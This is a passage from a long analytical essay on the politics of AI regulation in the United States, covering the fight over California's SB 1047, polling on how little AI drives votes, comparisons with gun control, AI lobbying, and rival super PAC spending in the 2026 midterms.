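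The September poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is the most trustworthy. After critics complained about its earlier surveys, AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found majority support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. When a later question named prominent people on each side, including Elon Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against, the bill's supporters led by only 48% to 33%. The names, or the different arguments that came with them, may have influenced respondents.

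Neither Rosenblatt's question nor the main question that Ball helped to write mentioned EA. Few Californians would have recognised the name, so arguments about start-ups and jobs were a better way to persuade them. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) came closest to testing the reputational attack. Its respondents learned that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", and still backed the bill by about three to one.

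### What the opponents argued

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, set out seven objections to SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener. It said the bill would burden start-ups, threaten founders with criminal penalties, create new liability, damage California's economy, rely on vague terms, impose an excessive shutdown requirement and favour closed models over open ones, which anyone can download and modify. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it interfered with trade between states. None of these objections concerned EA.

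Some of the claims about the bill were debatable readings of its text. Wiener said the bill did not apply to start-ups because of the $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many young AI companies raised more than that, and that anyone who modified a large model might also fall under the law. Supporters thought this was scaremongering.

OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle regulation and warned that companies might leave California, as Fortune (2024) reported. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, approved of making developers more accountable but thought the bill was based on a misunderstanding of how public and charitable groups build AI. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress among the bill's other opponents.

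Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the congressional group. She argued in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that reliable safety tests did not yet exist, that companies would stop sharing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse, and that the bill focused too much on "hypothetical existential risks" and too little on proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

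The movement's reputation could have contributed to that last objection without anyone mentioning EA. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, complained that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with science-fiction fears, when the bill dealt with engineered viruses and cyberattacks. The word "existential" made the bill sound more speculative than it was. But Lofgren's letter was more than name-calling, since she also cited research for her claim that there was little evidence of catastrophic harm from advanced models.

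Most of those who openly attacked the EA connection were investors and commentators. Tan and From the New World did so, as did Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which described the Center for AI Safety as "Effective Altruism-based" and said this explained the bill's supposed hostility to open models. Such attacks could have influenced private conversations in Sacramento, but Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz did not include them in their objections to Wiener.

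Supporters of the bill also raised their opponents' financial ties. Lovely pointed out that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and had a daughter on Google's legal team. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, had attacked the bill in Fortune without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's AI start-up. Newsom still appointed Li as an AI adviser on the day of the veto, which suggests that an undisclosed interest does little harm to someone an official already trusts.

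### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also said that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that California should base its rules on evidence of how AI was developing. Near the start of the message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

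Newsom did not mention EA, the bill's sponsors or their donors. He also rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. An official who wanted to exploit the movement's bad reputation would be unlikely to concede so much of its argument.

In his veto message, Newsom praised federal efforts to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", exactly the words Lofgren had used seven weeks earlier. The shared wording suggests that congressional Democrats influenced the message, and the governor's office had probably read their case closely. Lofgren welcomed the veto and again called for a framework based on "empirical data", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

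The bill's supporters didn't believe these were Newsom's real reasons. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that almost nobody had opposed SB 1047 for leaving small models alone. Its sources suspected that Newsom's donors had influenced him, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. They also mentioned Tan and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

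If the sources were right about the donors, reputation could still have played a part. Tan plainly disliked EA, and a donor's dislike can influence a governor even if he never puts it in writing. But the account comes from the losing side and includes no record of what the donors said. Conway also had AI investments, though no more than many others, and seemed to hold pro-innovation views that would have been reason enough to oppose the bill. Companies and donors with influence over Newsom could have asked for a veto regardless of EA's reputation.

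### Officials who moved towards regulation

Support for AI regulation was growing among local US politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, uses two surveys of elected officials in counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The polling organisation CivicPulse drew a random sample for each survey, with 524 complete responses in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later.

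| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support among local politicians rose between the two surveys even though FTX collapsed in that time, so the scandal did not turn them against regulation. ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the rise, as it is with the public. The increase was larger among Republicans, but not by a statistically significant amount. Support did not change significantly for any particular policy, including safety requirements for AI systems in use, which 72% favoured across the two surveys.

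CivicPulse questioned different people each time, and officials who answer surveys about AI may not be typical. The second survey came before Politico's story, the OpenAI crisis and SB 1047. The researchers do not seem to have published a third, so it is unclear whether Republican officials still supported regulation after Trump returned to office. Few of these officials had any power over AI policy. Most thought their local governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half did not feel informed enough to make them.

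Most local officials probably knew no more about EA than their voters did. The people most exposed to the reputational damage were a much smaller group in Washington and Silicon Valley who knew one another and followed the same arguments.

Even that group was divided. Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, as did the Hollywood union SAG-AFTRA. After the veto, Ball wrote that the safety movement was "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress, and hoped to agree with it on narrower measures such as audits or transparency. In the Hyperdimensional essay *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball warned the movement mainly against joining forces with people who disliked technology in general. Senator Scott Wiener has since joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking AI companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development,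 according to his office.

### Reputation or commercial interest?

Companies and investors might have fought SB 1047 just as hard if a firefighters' union had sponsored it, because testing costs money and liability for a catastrophe could ruin a company. This financial explanation is the main alternative to the theory that the movement's reputation did the damage, and the two lead to different predictions.

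Wiener told Lofgren that a number of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of a list of other California bills, which covered deepfakes, discrimination and the labelling of AI content. Those bills had no connection to EA, so this opposition is consistent with commercial interest being the main cause. Fortune (2025) reported that investors and executives have since put $100 million into a super PAC network to support AI-friendly candidates from both parties.

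If reputation was the main cause, we would expect to find people with no financial stake who abandoned rules they otherwise liked because of who backed them. Raji and other academics are the closest example, since they wanted AI regulated and distrusted Open Philanthropy. But they also disagreed with it about which harms mattered most, and might have rejected the same proposals from anyone.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which was narrower than SB 1047 and required the largest developers to disclose more about safety. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz again objected to state rules, as Wiener discussed in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. EA was no more popular among technology investors than a year before, yet Newsom signed the bill that September. He seems to have cared more about the bill's content than about its author's allies. The comparison is imperfect,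 because AI had advanced in the meantime and Newsom had appointed experts to advise on a replacement for SB 1047.

Musk's behaviour also fits the commercial explanation better than one based on EA's reputation. In 2024 that reputation did not stop him from endorsing a bill with an EA-funded sponsor. In May 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, he reportedly joined Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in persuading Trump to drop an executive order on the most advanced models. By then Musk's AI company was part of SpaceX, which had become far more valuable.

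OpenAI's change of position is harder to interpret. The company opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, although the bill was much milder than the licensing agency Altman had once suggested to the Senate. The boardroom crisis came between the two and might have turned OpenAI's leaders against the movement's ideas. But the company was also now responding to an actual bill, and companies often support regulation until they see the details.

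Commercial interest is therefore enough to explain most of the organised opposition to SB 1047, though reputation may have played a smaller role. An investor who opposes a bill because of its cost has a strong incentive to call it an EA plot, and an official who wants to please the investor may find the label useful. The label could then make the bill easier to oppose, even though it wasn't the original reason for the opposition.

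Researchers could separate the two by running the sponsor-name experiment on congressional staff instead of voters and comparing how many offices agreed to a meeting. Nobody seems to have published such a study. The clearest known case of an official citing something other than policy is still the White House advice that Trump should not meet Amodei, which could have had several motives.

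## How little AI counts when people vote

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though the fairest poll found that most California voters supported it. A politician who vetoes a popular bill is betting that few of its supporters will remember the veto when they next vote.

The bet is safe if support is shallow, meaning that many people agree with a policy, but few of them rank the issue among the most important and even fewer would change their vote over it. Polls measure agreement fairly well and ranking adequately, but they measure changed votes badly because people often can't say why they voted as they did. Shallow support can still be sincere, since someone may want AI companies to test their models and still choose a senator because of grocery prices.

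### Issue publics

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of shallow opinion in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers at the University of Michigan had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews for no visible reason. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views and most of the rest were answering almost at random. The people with firm views differed from issue to issue, and Converse called each such group an issue public.

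Jon Krosnick developed the idea in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), which used national election surveys. People who said an issue was extremely important to them personally had steadier opinions on it and gave it more weight when they judged candidates. Most people felt this way about only a few issues. In later work, Krosnick and two colleagues traced personal importance to a material interest in the outcome, a bond with a group that the policy affects, or a deeply held value.

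The risk of an AI catastrophe is poorly suited to creating an issue public because it threatens everyone about equally, so no group has more reason than others to organise against it. People who live near a proposed data centre have more reason than others to organise against that.

### Votes at stake

A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill can put the problem as a sum:

votes at stake = (share in favour × chance each changes a vote) − (share against × chance each changes a vote)

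In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. If 1% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would switch candidates over the issue, each side would have about the same number of switchers, roughly 0.8% of Americans. These switching rates are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

(75% × 1%) − (4% × 20%) = 0.75% − 0.80% = −0.05%

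In a House race with 300,000 voters, the legislator would gain 2,250 votes by supporting the bill and lose 2,400. That is a net loss of 150 votes, even though supporters outnumber opponents by almost 19 to 1 in the polls.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 2% of supporters would switch instead of 1%, the bill's backer gains a net 2,100 votes, enough to decide a close race. With YouGov's shares of supporters and opponents, opponents would need to be about 19 times as likely to switch as supporters for the votes gained and lost to cancel out.

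Opponents of regulation need much less of an advantage if the poll offers a more attractive alternative to it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a September 2026 survey in which 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, while 26% preferred that government stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Opponents would then need to be only two and a half times as likely to switch as supporters. But many of the 26% probably like free markets in general, and such people are less likely to switch than the committed opponents who want existing AI rules cut.

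The formula also applies only when the candidates disagree. If both promise the same thing, voters have no reason to switch over it, however strongly they feel. Before the midterms, Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy, from sceptic to booster. The parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). A voter who wanted stricter safety rules and knew only the candidates' parties would have had little basis for choosing between them.

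### Where AI ranks among the issues

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. This is a hard test because the question doesn't mention AI. In 2023 and 2024, answers about technology of any kind rarely exceeded about 1%, even as majorities told other pollsters that AI needed more regulation.

AI had become a more common campaign topic by 2026, mostly because of data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says they were practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (August 2026) describes candidates in both parties running advertisements against data centres and public opinion shifting from cautious optimism to dislike.

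But when people had to choose between issues, AI still came near the bottom. *Opposition to data centers growing* (Emerson College Polling, 2026) reported a July survey of likely voters in which 28% named threats to democracy as the top issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% health care, leaving 16% for everything else, including AI. In September, a new organisation commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Its founder, Alex Bores, is a New York politician who had lost a run for Congress that the AI industry opposed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI came last of 13 issues voters in that poll said they cared about. Half of those voters thought AI was moving too fast. An NBC News poll in October found that 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country.

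The lowest figure came after the election, when Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar on 10 November that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that had driven people's votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) also reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

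A Republican pollster has some reason to play down an issue that may have hurt Republicans. But Bores's group had every reason to play up AI, and its poll ranked the issue just as low, so the result is credible.

The ranking could still change quickly. In Emerson's polling, the share of people naming threats to democracy as the top issue rose by ten points in one month, while the share naming the economy fell by eleven. People's choice of top issue partly reflects recent news.

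### One percent or 56 percent

A very different number circulated in the days after the election. *Tech Insider* (2026), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, repeats a news site's headline that "56% Cite AI in Vote". The site had quoted EPIC's president, and its headline includes neither the pollster nor the question asked.

The figure most likely comes from the Election Day exit polls. Reason reports that a majority of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half. The networks have long pooled their exit polling, so these are probably two reports of the same survey. If so, "AI data centers" became "AI" in the headline. Many voters who dislike data centres are thinking about electricity bills and water, and may have no opinion on how companies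 should test their models.

The format of the question matters even more. Cygnal seems to have had people choose what drove their vote from a list, so they had to weigh AI against inflation and the president. The exit poll asked about data centres separately, and voters could also call any number of other things a major factor. The polls from the last weeks of the campaign fall between these two.

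| Poll (2026) | What people had to judge | Result for AI or data centres | Other issues in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI 1% | AI came last |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% | Cost of living came first |
| Gallup, October | Whether each issue is extremely important to their vote for Congress | Data centre construction 30% | Iran 47% |
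| AP-NORC, October | Which issues are among the most important to their vote | AI 35% | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI data centres were crucial or a major factor | More than half | Economics mattered most to voters |

*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the Gallup and AP-NORC figures, and *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) summarizes the exit poll's main finding.

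AP-NORC's five percentages add up to 337, so the average person counted more than three of the five issues among the most important. An issue that 35% of people rated that highly, compared with 85% for the economy, isn't necessarily deciding many votes. The share rises down the table as the questions become easier to say yes to, so 1% and 56% don't contradict each other. Neither figure is the number of people who changed their vote.

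The CBS analysis comes closest to that. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but this does not show that the issue changed their votes. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so their opposition did not outweigh party loyalty.

Researchers have tried to find the effect in election results instead. Newsweek counted 13 AI boosters among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, and concluded that the most enthusiastic supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. But Republicans who lose in a bad year mostly hold competitive seats, whatever they think of AI. The count would be informative only if compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similar seats.

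Reason mentions contrary evidence that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. This isn't decisive either, because Democrats in difficult races may have been the most willing to try the message. Reason's own explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less of a difference to advertise. Politicians can adopt a popular position because they fear losing votes over it, and the issue then doesn't change how people vote.

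AI may also have influenced votes through concern about prices. Voters' main objection to data centres is that they could raise electricity prices, and in NBC's October poll more people chose the cost of living as their top concern than anything else. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darlene Graham after running advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline" and claimed she cared more about a data centre than about living expenses. Someone who changed sides because of those advertisements might well have told Cygnal that prices drove their vote. The 1% is therefore a low estimate of how much AI mattered in any form, though it is a better guide to how many people voted on AI as an issue in its own right.

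### What worries the people who want rules

A large majority is easier to ignore if its members want different things. In polling by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, 42% of Americans named jobs when asked about the dangers of AI, and 12% named AI wiping out humanity. The AI safety movement has built much of its case around the danger of extinction.

Even people who worry about AI taking jobs mostly worry about other people's jobs. Most adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but Quinnipiac University has found that far fewer workers are worried about their own.

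| Employed adults, on AI making their job obsolete | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Somewhat concerned | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| Not so concerned | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| Not concerned at all | 55% | 56% | 48% |

The share of workers who were at least somewhat concerned fell from 24% to 21%, then rose to 30% in the last year. If the rise continues, AI could acquire the kind of issue public Krosnick described, made up of people with a material interest. So far only one worker in ten is very concerned. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told the Newsweek webinar that young union members in Michigan felt a lot of stress about what AI would mean for their workplaces. The very concerned may therefore be concentrated among people starting their careers.

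Opponents of data centres have other reasons. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults by researchers at the University of Massachusetts, 65% opposed building one in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. The researchers' Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that when respondents were asked to explain their view in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise. Some of these opinions may not be firm. According to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, many people in a Politico poll admitted that they knew little about the facilities, and their views shifted noticeably during the survey.

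Mamo thought that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" and that they felt the world was changing too fast for them to control. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same audience that these broader anxieties affected how people saw data centres. If they are right, the complaints have a common source, and a campaign might be able to unite them.

A law has to address a specific problem, however. A worker afraid of losing their job might want retraining or rules on AI-related layoffs, and a homeowner might want a limit on electricity rates. Neither gains anything directly from mandatory safety tests. Persily similarly argued that existing liability law could address some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for an existential risk.

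This weakens the case that voters have given Congress a mandate for rules against catastrophe. A legislator can respond to the 75% who want more regulation by passing a bill on deepfakes, children's chatbots or electricity prices, and truthfully claim to have done what the public asked. Very few voters would punish the legislator for leaving out safety tests, because very few had them in mind. Majority support for regulation in general helps the movement only if someone else has already persuaded officials to act on AI and the movement can influence what goes into the bill.

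Most people take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously when a pollster describes it, though it is seldom the risk they bring up themselves. In a September 2026 survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Officials would meet little public resistance if they acted to prevent a catastrophe, but also little public pressure to act.

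### The comparison with gun control

Background checks on gun buyers are a well-known American example of a popular policy that Congress would not pass. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, Pew Research Center found that 85% of Americans favoured checks on private and gun show sales. That April, a bill to extend checks to gun shows and internet sales got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

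In the same Pew survey, 23% of people who thought protecting gun rights was more important than controlling guns had given money to an organisation that took a position on gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. The gun-rights side was also more likely to have contacted a public official. A senator who judged opinion by letters and donations would have seen a much more even contest than the polls showed.

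Senators seem to have responded to this. *Guns and Votes* (2014), by Laurent Bouton, Paola Conconi and two colleagues, found that senators were more likely to vote for gun rights when their election was near. Only a third of senators face re-election every two years, so on any given bill some are close to an election and others are years away from one. The effect appeared only among Democrats, and only in states where the group of pro-gun voters was neither very small nor very large, as the formula predicts. A senator can ignore pro-gun voters where they are few, and probably votes with them all the time where they are numerous. In between, an intense minority can change a senator's vote against the wishes of most of the state.

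Opponents of AI regulation have no following among voters comparable to that of the gun lobby. In *Firepower* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe showed how the National Rifle Association spent decades turning gun ownership into a political identity, partly through its magazine, and how its members used the same language in letters to newspapers. Gun owners also have something of their own to lose. The 4% of Americans who want less regulation of AI have no such organisation, and most have no such stake. A switching rate of 20% might be plausible for committed gun-rights voters, but it is probably much too high for this group. The strength of the opposition to AI rules comes from companies and investors, who have few votes but can spend on campaigns.

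If anything, the minority of voters who feel strongly about AI is forming on the side of restriction. Three in ten registered voters told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote, and communities voted against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Nothing like this happened with background checks in 2013. But the movement can't simply count on these voters to support its own goals, since keeping a data centre out of a town doesn't change how companies test their models.

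AI also divides the parties less than guns do. Democrats and Republicans have disagreed about guns for decades, and a voter who cares about guns usually knows which party to support. Most voters in both parties want AI regulated, and their representatives hardly differ on safety. AI rules therefore have a better chance of attracting votes from both parties in Congress, but supporters of those rules have fewer ways to reward or punish politicians at elections.

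Polls also overstated support for background checks. Maine and Nevada put wider checks on the ballot in 2016, and voters heard the arguments against them during the campaigns. Maine rejected the checks, and Nevada approved them by less than a percentage point. So part of the reason a passive majority seemed to lose to an active minority is that the majority was smaller than pollsters had reported. AI safety rules have not faced a test like this, so support for them could also shrink under a well-funded opposition campaign.

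Congress did pass a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It added checks on buyers under 21, and 15 Republican senators voted for it. Support for background checks had been high throughout, but the killings made the issue urgent enough for some senators to act. An AI disaster might similarly lead senators to act on AI rules that most people already say they want.

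## Why officials can act against a majority

Congress took more than nine years to pass even a narrow version of the gun background checks that most Americans wanted. Political scientists have compared thousands of poll results with what governments later did, and found that popular proposals often fail.

### How often policy follows opinion

The best-known comparison is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among middle-income people and among people richer than 90% of the country. They also recorded which side a set of powerful interest groups had taken.

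Middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each seemed to influence policy when the researchers looked at them separately. In a model that included all three, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect, while the other two groups had large effects. Many news outlets took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy.

Critics replied that the model could not separate the influence of two groups that mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the original model tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary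 citizens. Gilens and Page answer that people have no influence of their own if they get what they want only because richer people also want it.

This dispute matters less for AI, because nothing suggests that affluent Americans oppose AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support rose with education, which usually goes with income. Interest groups are a likelier obstacle, as is the difficulty of changing federal policy, which the critics don't dispute. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes that about 80% of the public favoured happened only 43% of the time. An AI law with that much support would therefore be more likely to fail than pass, even if its opponents were no stronger than usual.

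State governments are little better at following majority opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies across all 50 states. National polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there, so they estimated it from national answers and the makeup of each state's population. States where more people wanted a policy were more likely to have it, but policy matched what the state's majority wanted only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that got more public attention.

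Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, explains why public attention might matter. These rules are technical and few voters follow them, so politicians gain nothing by mastering them and journalists rarely write about them. Managers know more about them than anyone else. Governments therefore leave much of the drafting to people managers trust, and managers usually get the rules they want. When the public pays attention, as it has with executive pay, managers' expertise counts for less and politicians have a reason to take on business.

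AI regulation was a quiet subject in this sense in 2023 and 2024, when hardly anyone named technology as the country's most important problem. It drew more public attention as data centres spread. Culpepper's theory predicts that AI companies would get their way more easily in those earlier years than by 2026. Newsom's decisions loosely fit that prediction. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025, but SB 53 was also much milder.

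### What politicians think voters want

An official may also go against a majority without knowing it. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked nearly 4,000 state politicians and candidates to estimate support for various policies in their districts, then compared the answers with estimates from polls. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) reports that politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Republicans were often wrong by more than 20 points, and the error was especially large on background checks for gun buyers. The researchers attributed this to conservative constituents contacting politicians, particularly Republican politicians, more often.

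Congressional offices make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, reports a 2016 survey of about 100 senior aides on five policies, including background checks and limits on carbon dioxide. Most aides misjudged opinion in their state or district, and those whose offices relied more on business groups for information did worse. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was small and most invited aides did not reply, but the pattern agrees with Broockman and Skovron's much larger survey.

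In two field experiments, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter tried to correct such errors by offering state legislators accurate figures on opinion in their own districts. Few legislators looked at the figures, and the offer did not make their later guesses about district opinion more accurate.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study on AI. It isn't obvious which way officials would err, because regulating AI is not a clearly liberal or conservative cause. A legislator who has heard from ten companies and two campaigners could easily underestimate support, while one whose town is fighting a data centre might overestimate how many people want safety tests. If Kalla and Porter's result applies, the many AI polls that campaigners commission probably influence officials less than the campaigners hope.

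### Who lobbies on AI

Most federal AI lobbyists work for business. Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, and found that corporations and their trade groups had hired about 85% of them. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier.

These counts exaggerate the opposition to regulation. They treat a hospital chain asking how an AI bill would affect its billing software the same as a company trying to defeat the bill. Some of the companies also want at least some rules.

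The developers' own spending on lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic, which supports more regulation than OpenAI does, also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported more than $26 million, though that total also covers issues other than AI, such as children's safety and privacy.

Executives also give directly to politicians. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a list of such gifts for the 2026 campaign, records $108,887 from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both men hold safe seats, so the money can't have been meant to help them win reelection. Donors more often give to party leaders to stay on good terms with whoever will decide which bills get a vote.

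On the other side are groups like Encode AI, which has a small staff in Washington, and broader consumer organisations for which AI is one issue among many. They have experts and some rich donors. But no group devoted to AI safety has close to the millions of dues-paying members of the National Rifle Association, so these groups can't easily get large numbers of constituents to write to their senators. A campaign without many members can try to compensate by spending on elections, and both sides of the AI debate were doing this by the end of 2025.

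### Two super PAC networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Other backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 suspected of lobbying for its veto. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Its Think Big arm spends in Democratic races, and its American Mission arm spends in Republican ones.

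Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter rules on finance, found only $75.1 million in official filings by the group's main committee up to March 2026. The larger figure probably includes pledges that donors had not yet paid.

Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had been tough on the industry, and smaller sums against other critics. It also backed friendly candidates in both parties. Brown lost, and Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency like the dollar. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, became one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

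In response, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former House members from opposite parties, founded Public First in November 2025 to elect candidates who want stronger safeguards. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. It also has a non-profit, Public First Action, that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June, Public First Action had announced $80 million in total, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

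The two networks disagree less than their adverts suggest. Both want some protection for children online. Leading the Future says it supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, though it fought the stronger original. Public First has defended state laws against preemption, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Much of the argument is therefore about how strong a federal law should be and whether states may act before one passes.

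Leading the Future and Public First both hoped to influence politicians beyond the races they entered. Adam Billen of Encode AI told Politico, in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), that Leading the Future's goal was "to scare other legislators into submission". Billen works for the other side, but Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, gave a similar account in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He described the spending as partly a signal to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry and Public First promising to protect those who did.

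A super PAC can't afford to fight every legislator who might sponsor an AI bill, but if the threat of defeat deters legislators, the PAC only has to beat one or two of them publicly.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for an open seat in Congress in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the June primary would in effect decide the election. Many journalists also live there, which made it a good place to send a message.

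The threat reached some of the politicians it was meant for. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in a group of about 20 state politicians working on technology, told Politico that "a bunch of us" were watching the race, and called the prospect "terrifying". She also said the pressure had made them more willing to help one another. Bores wrote in The Nation (2026) that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. This would be the clearest sign that the threat was working, but Bores was campaigning at the time and did not name the leaders.

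Published totals for the race vary widely because they count different groups.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New Republic, primary day | $10 million | Over $7 million | One PAC linked to Anthropic, and Leading the Future |
| Sataua | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | The Public First and Leading the Future networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All super PACs in favour of AI safety, and Leading the Future |
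| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | – | The two networks |

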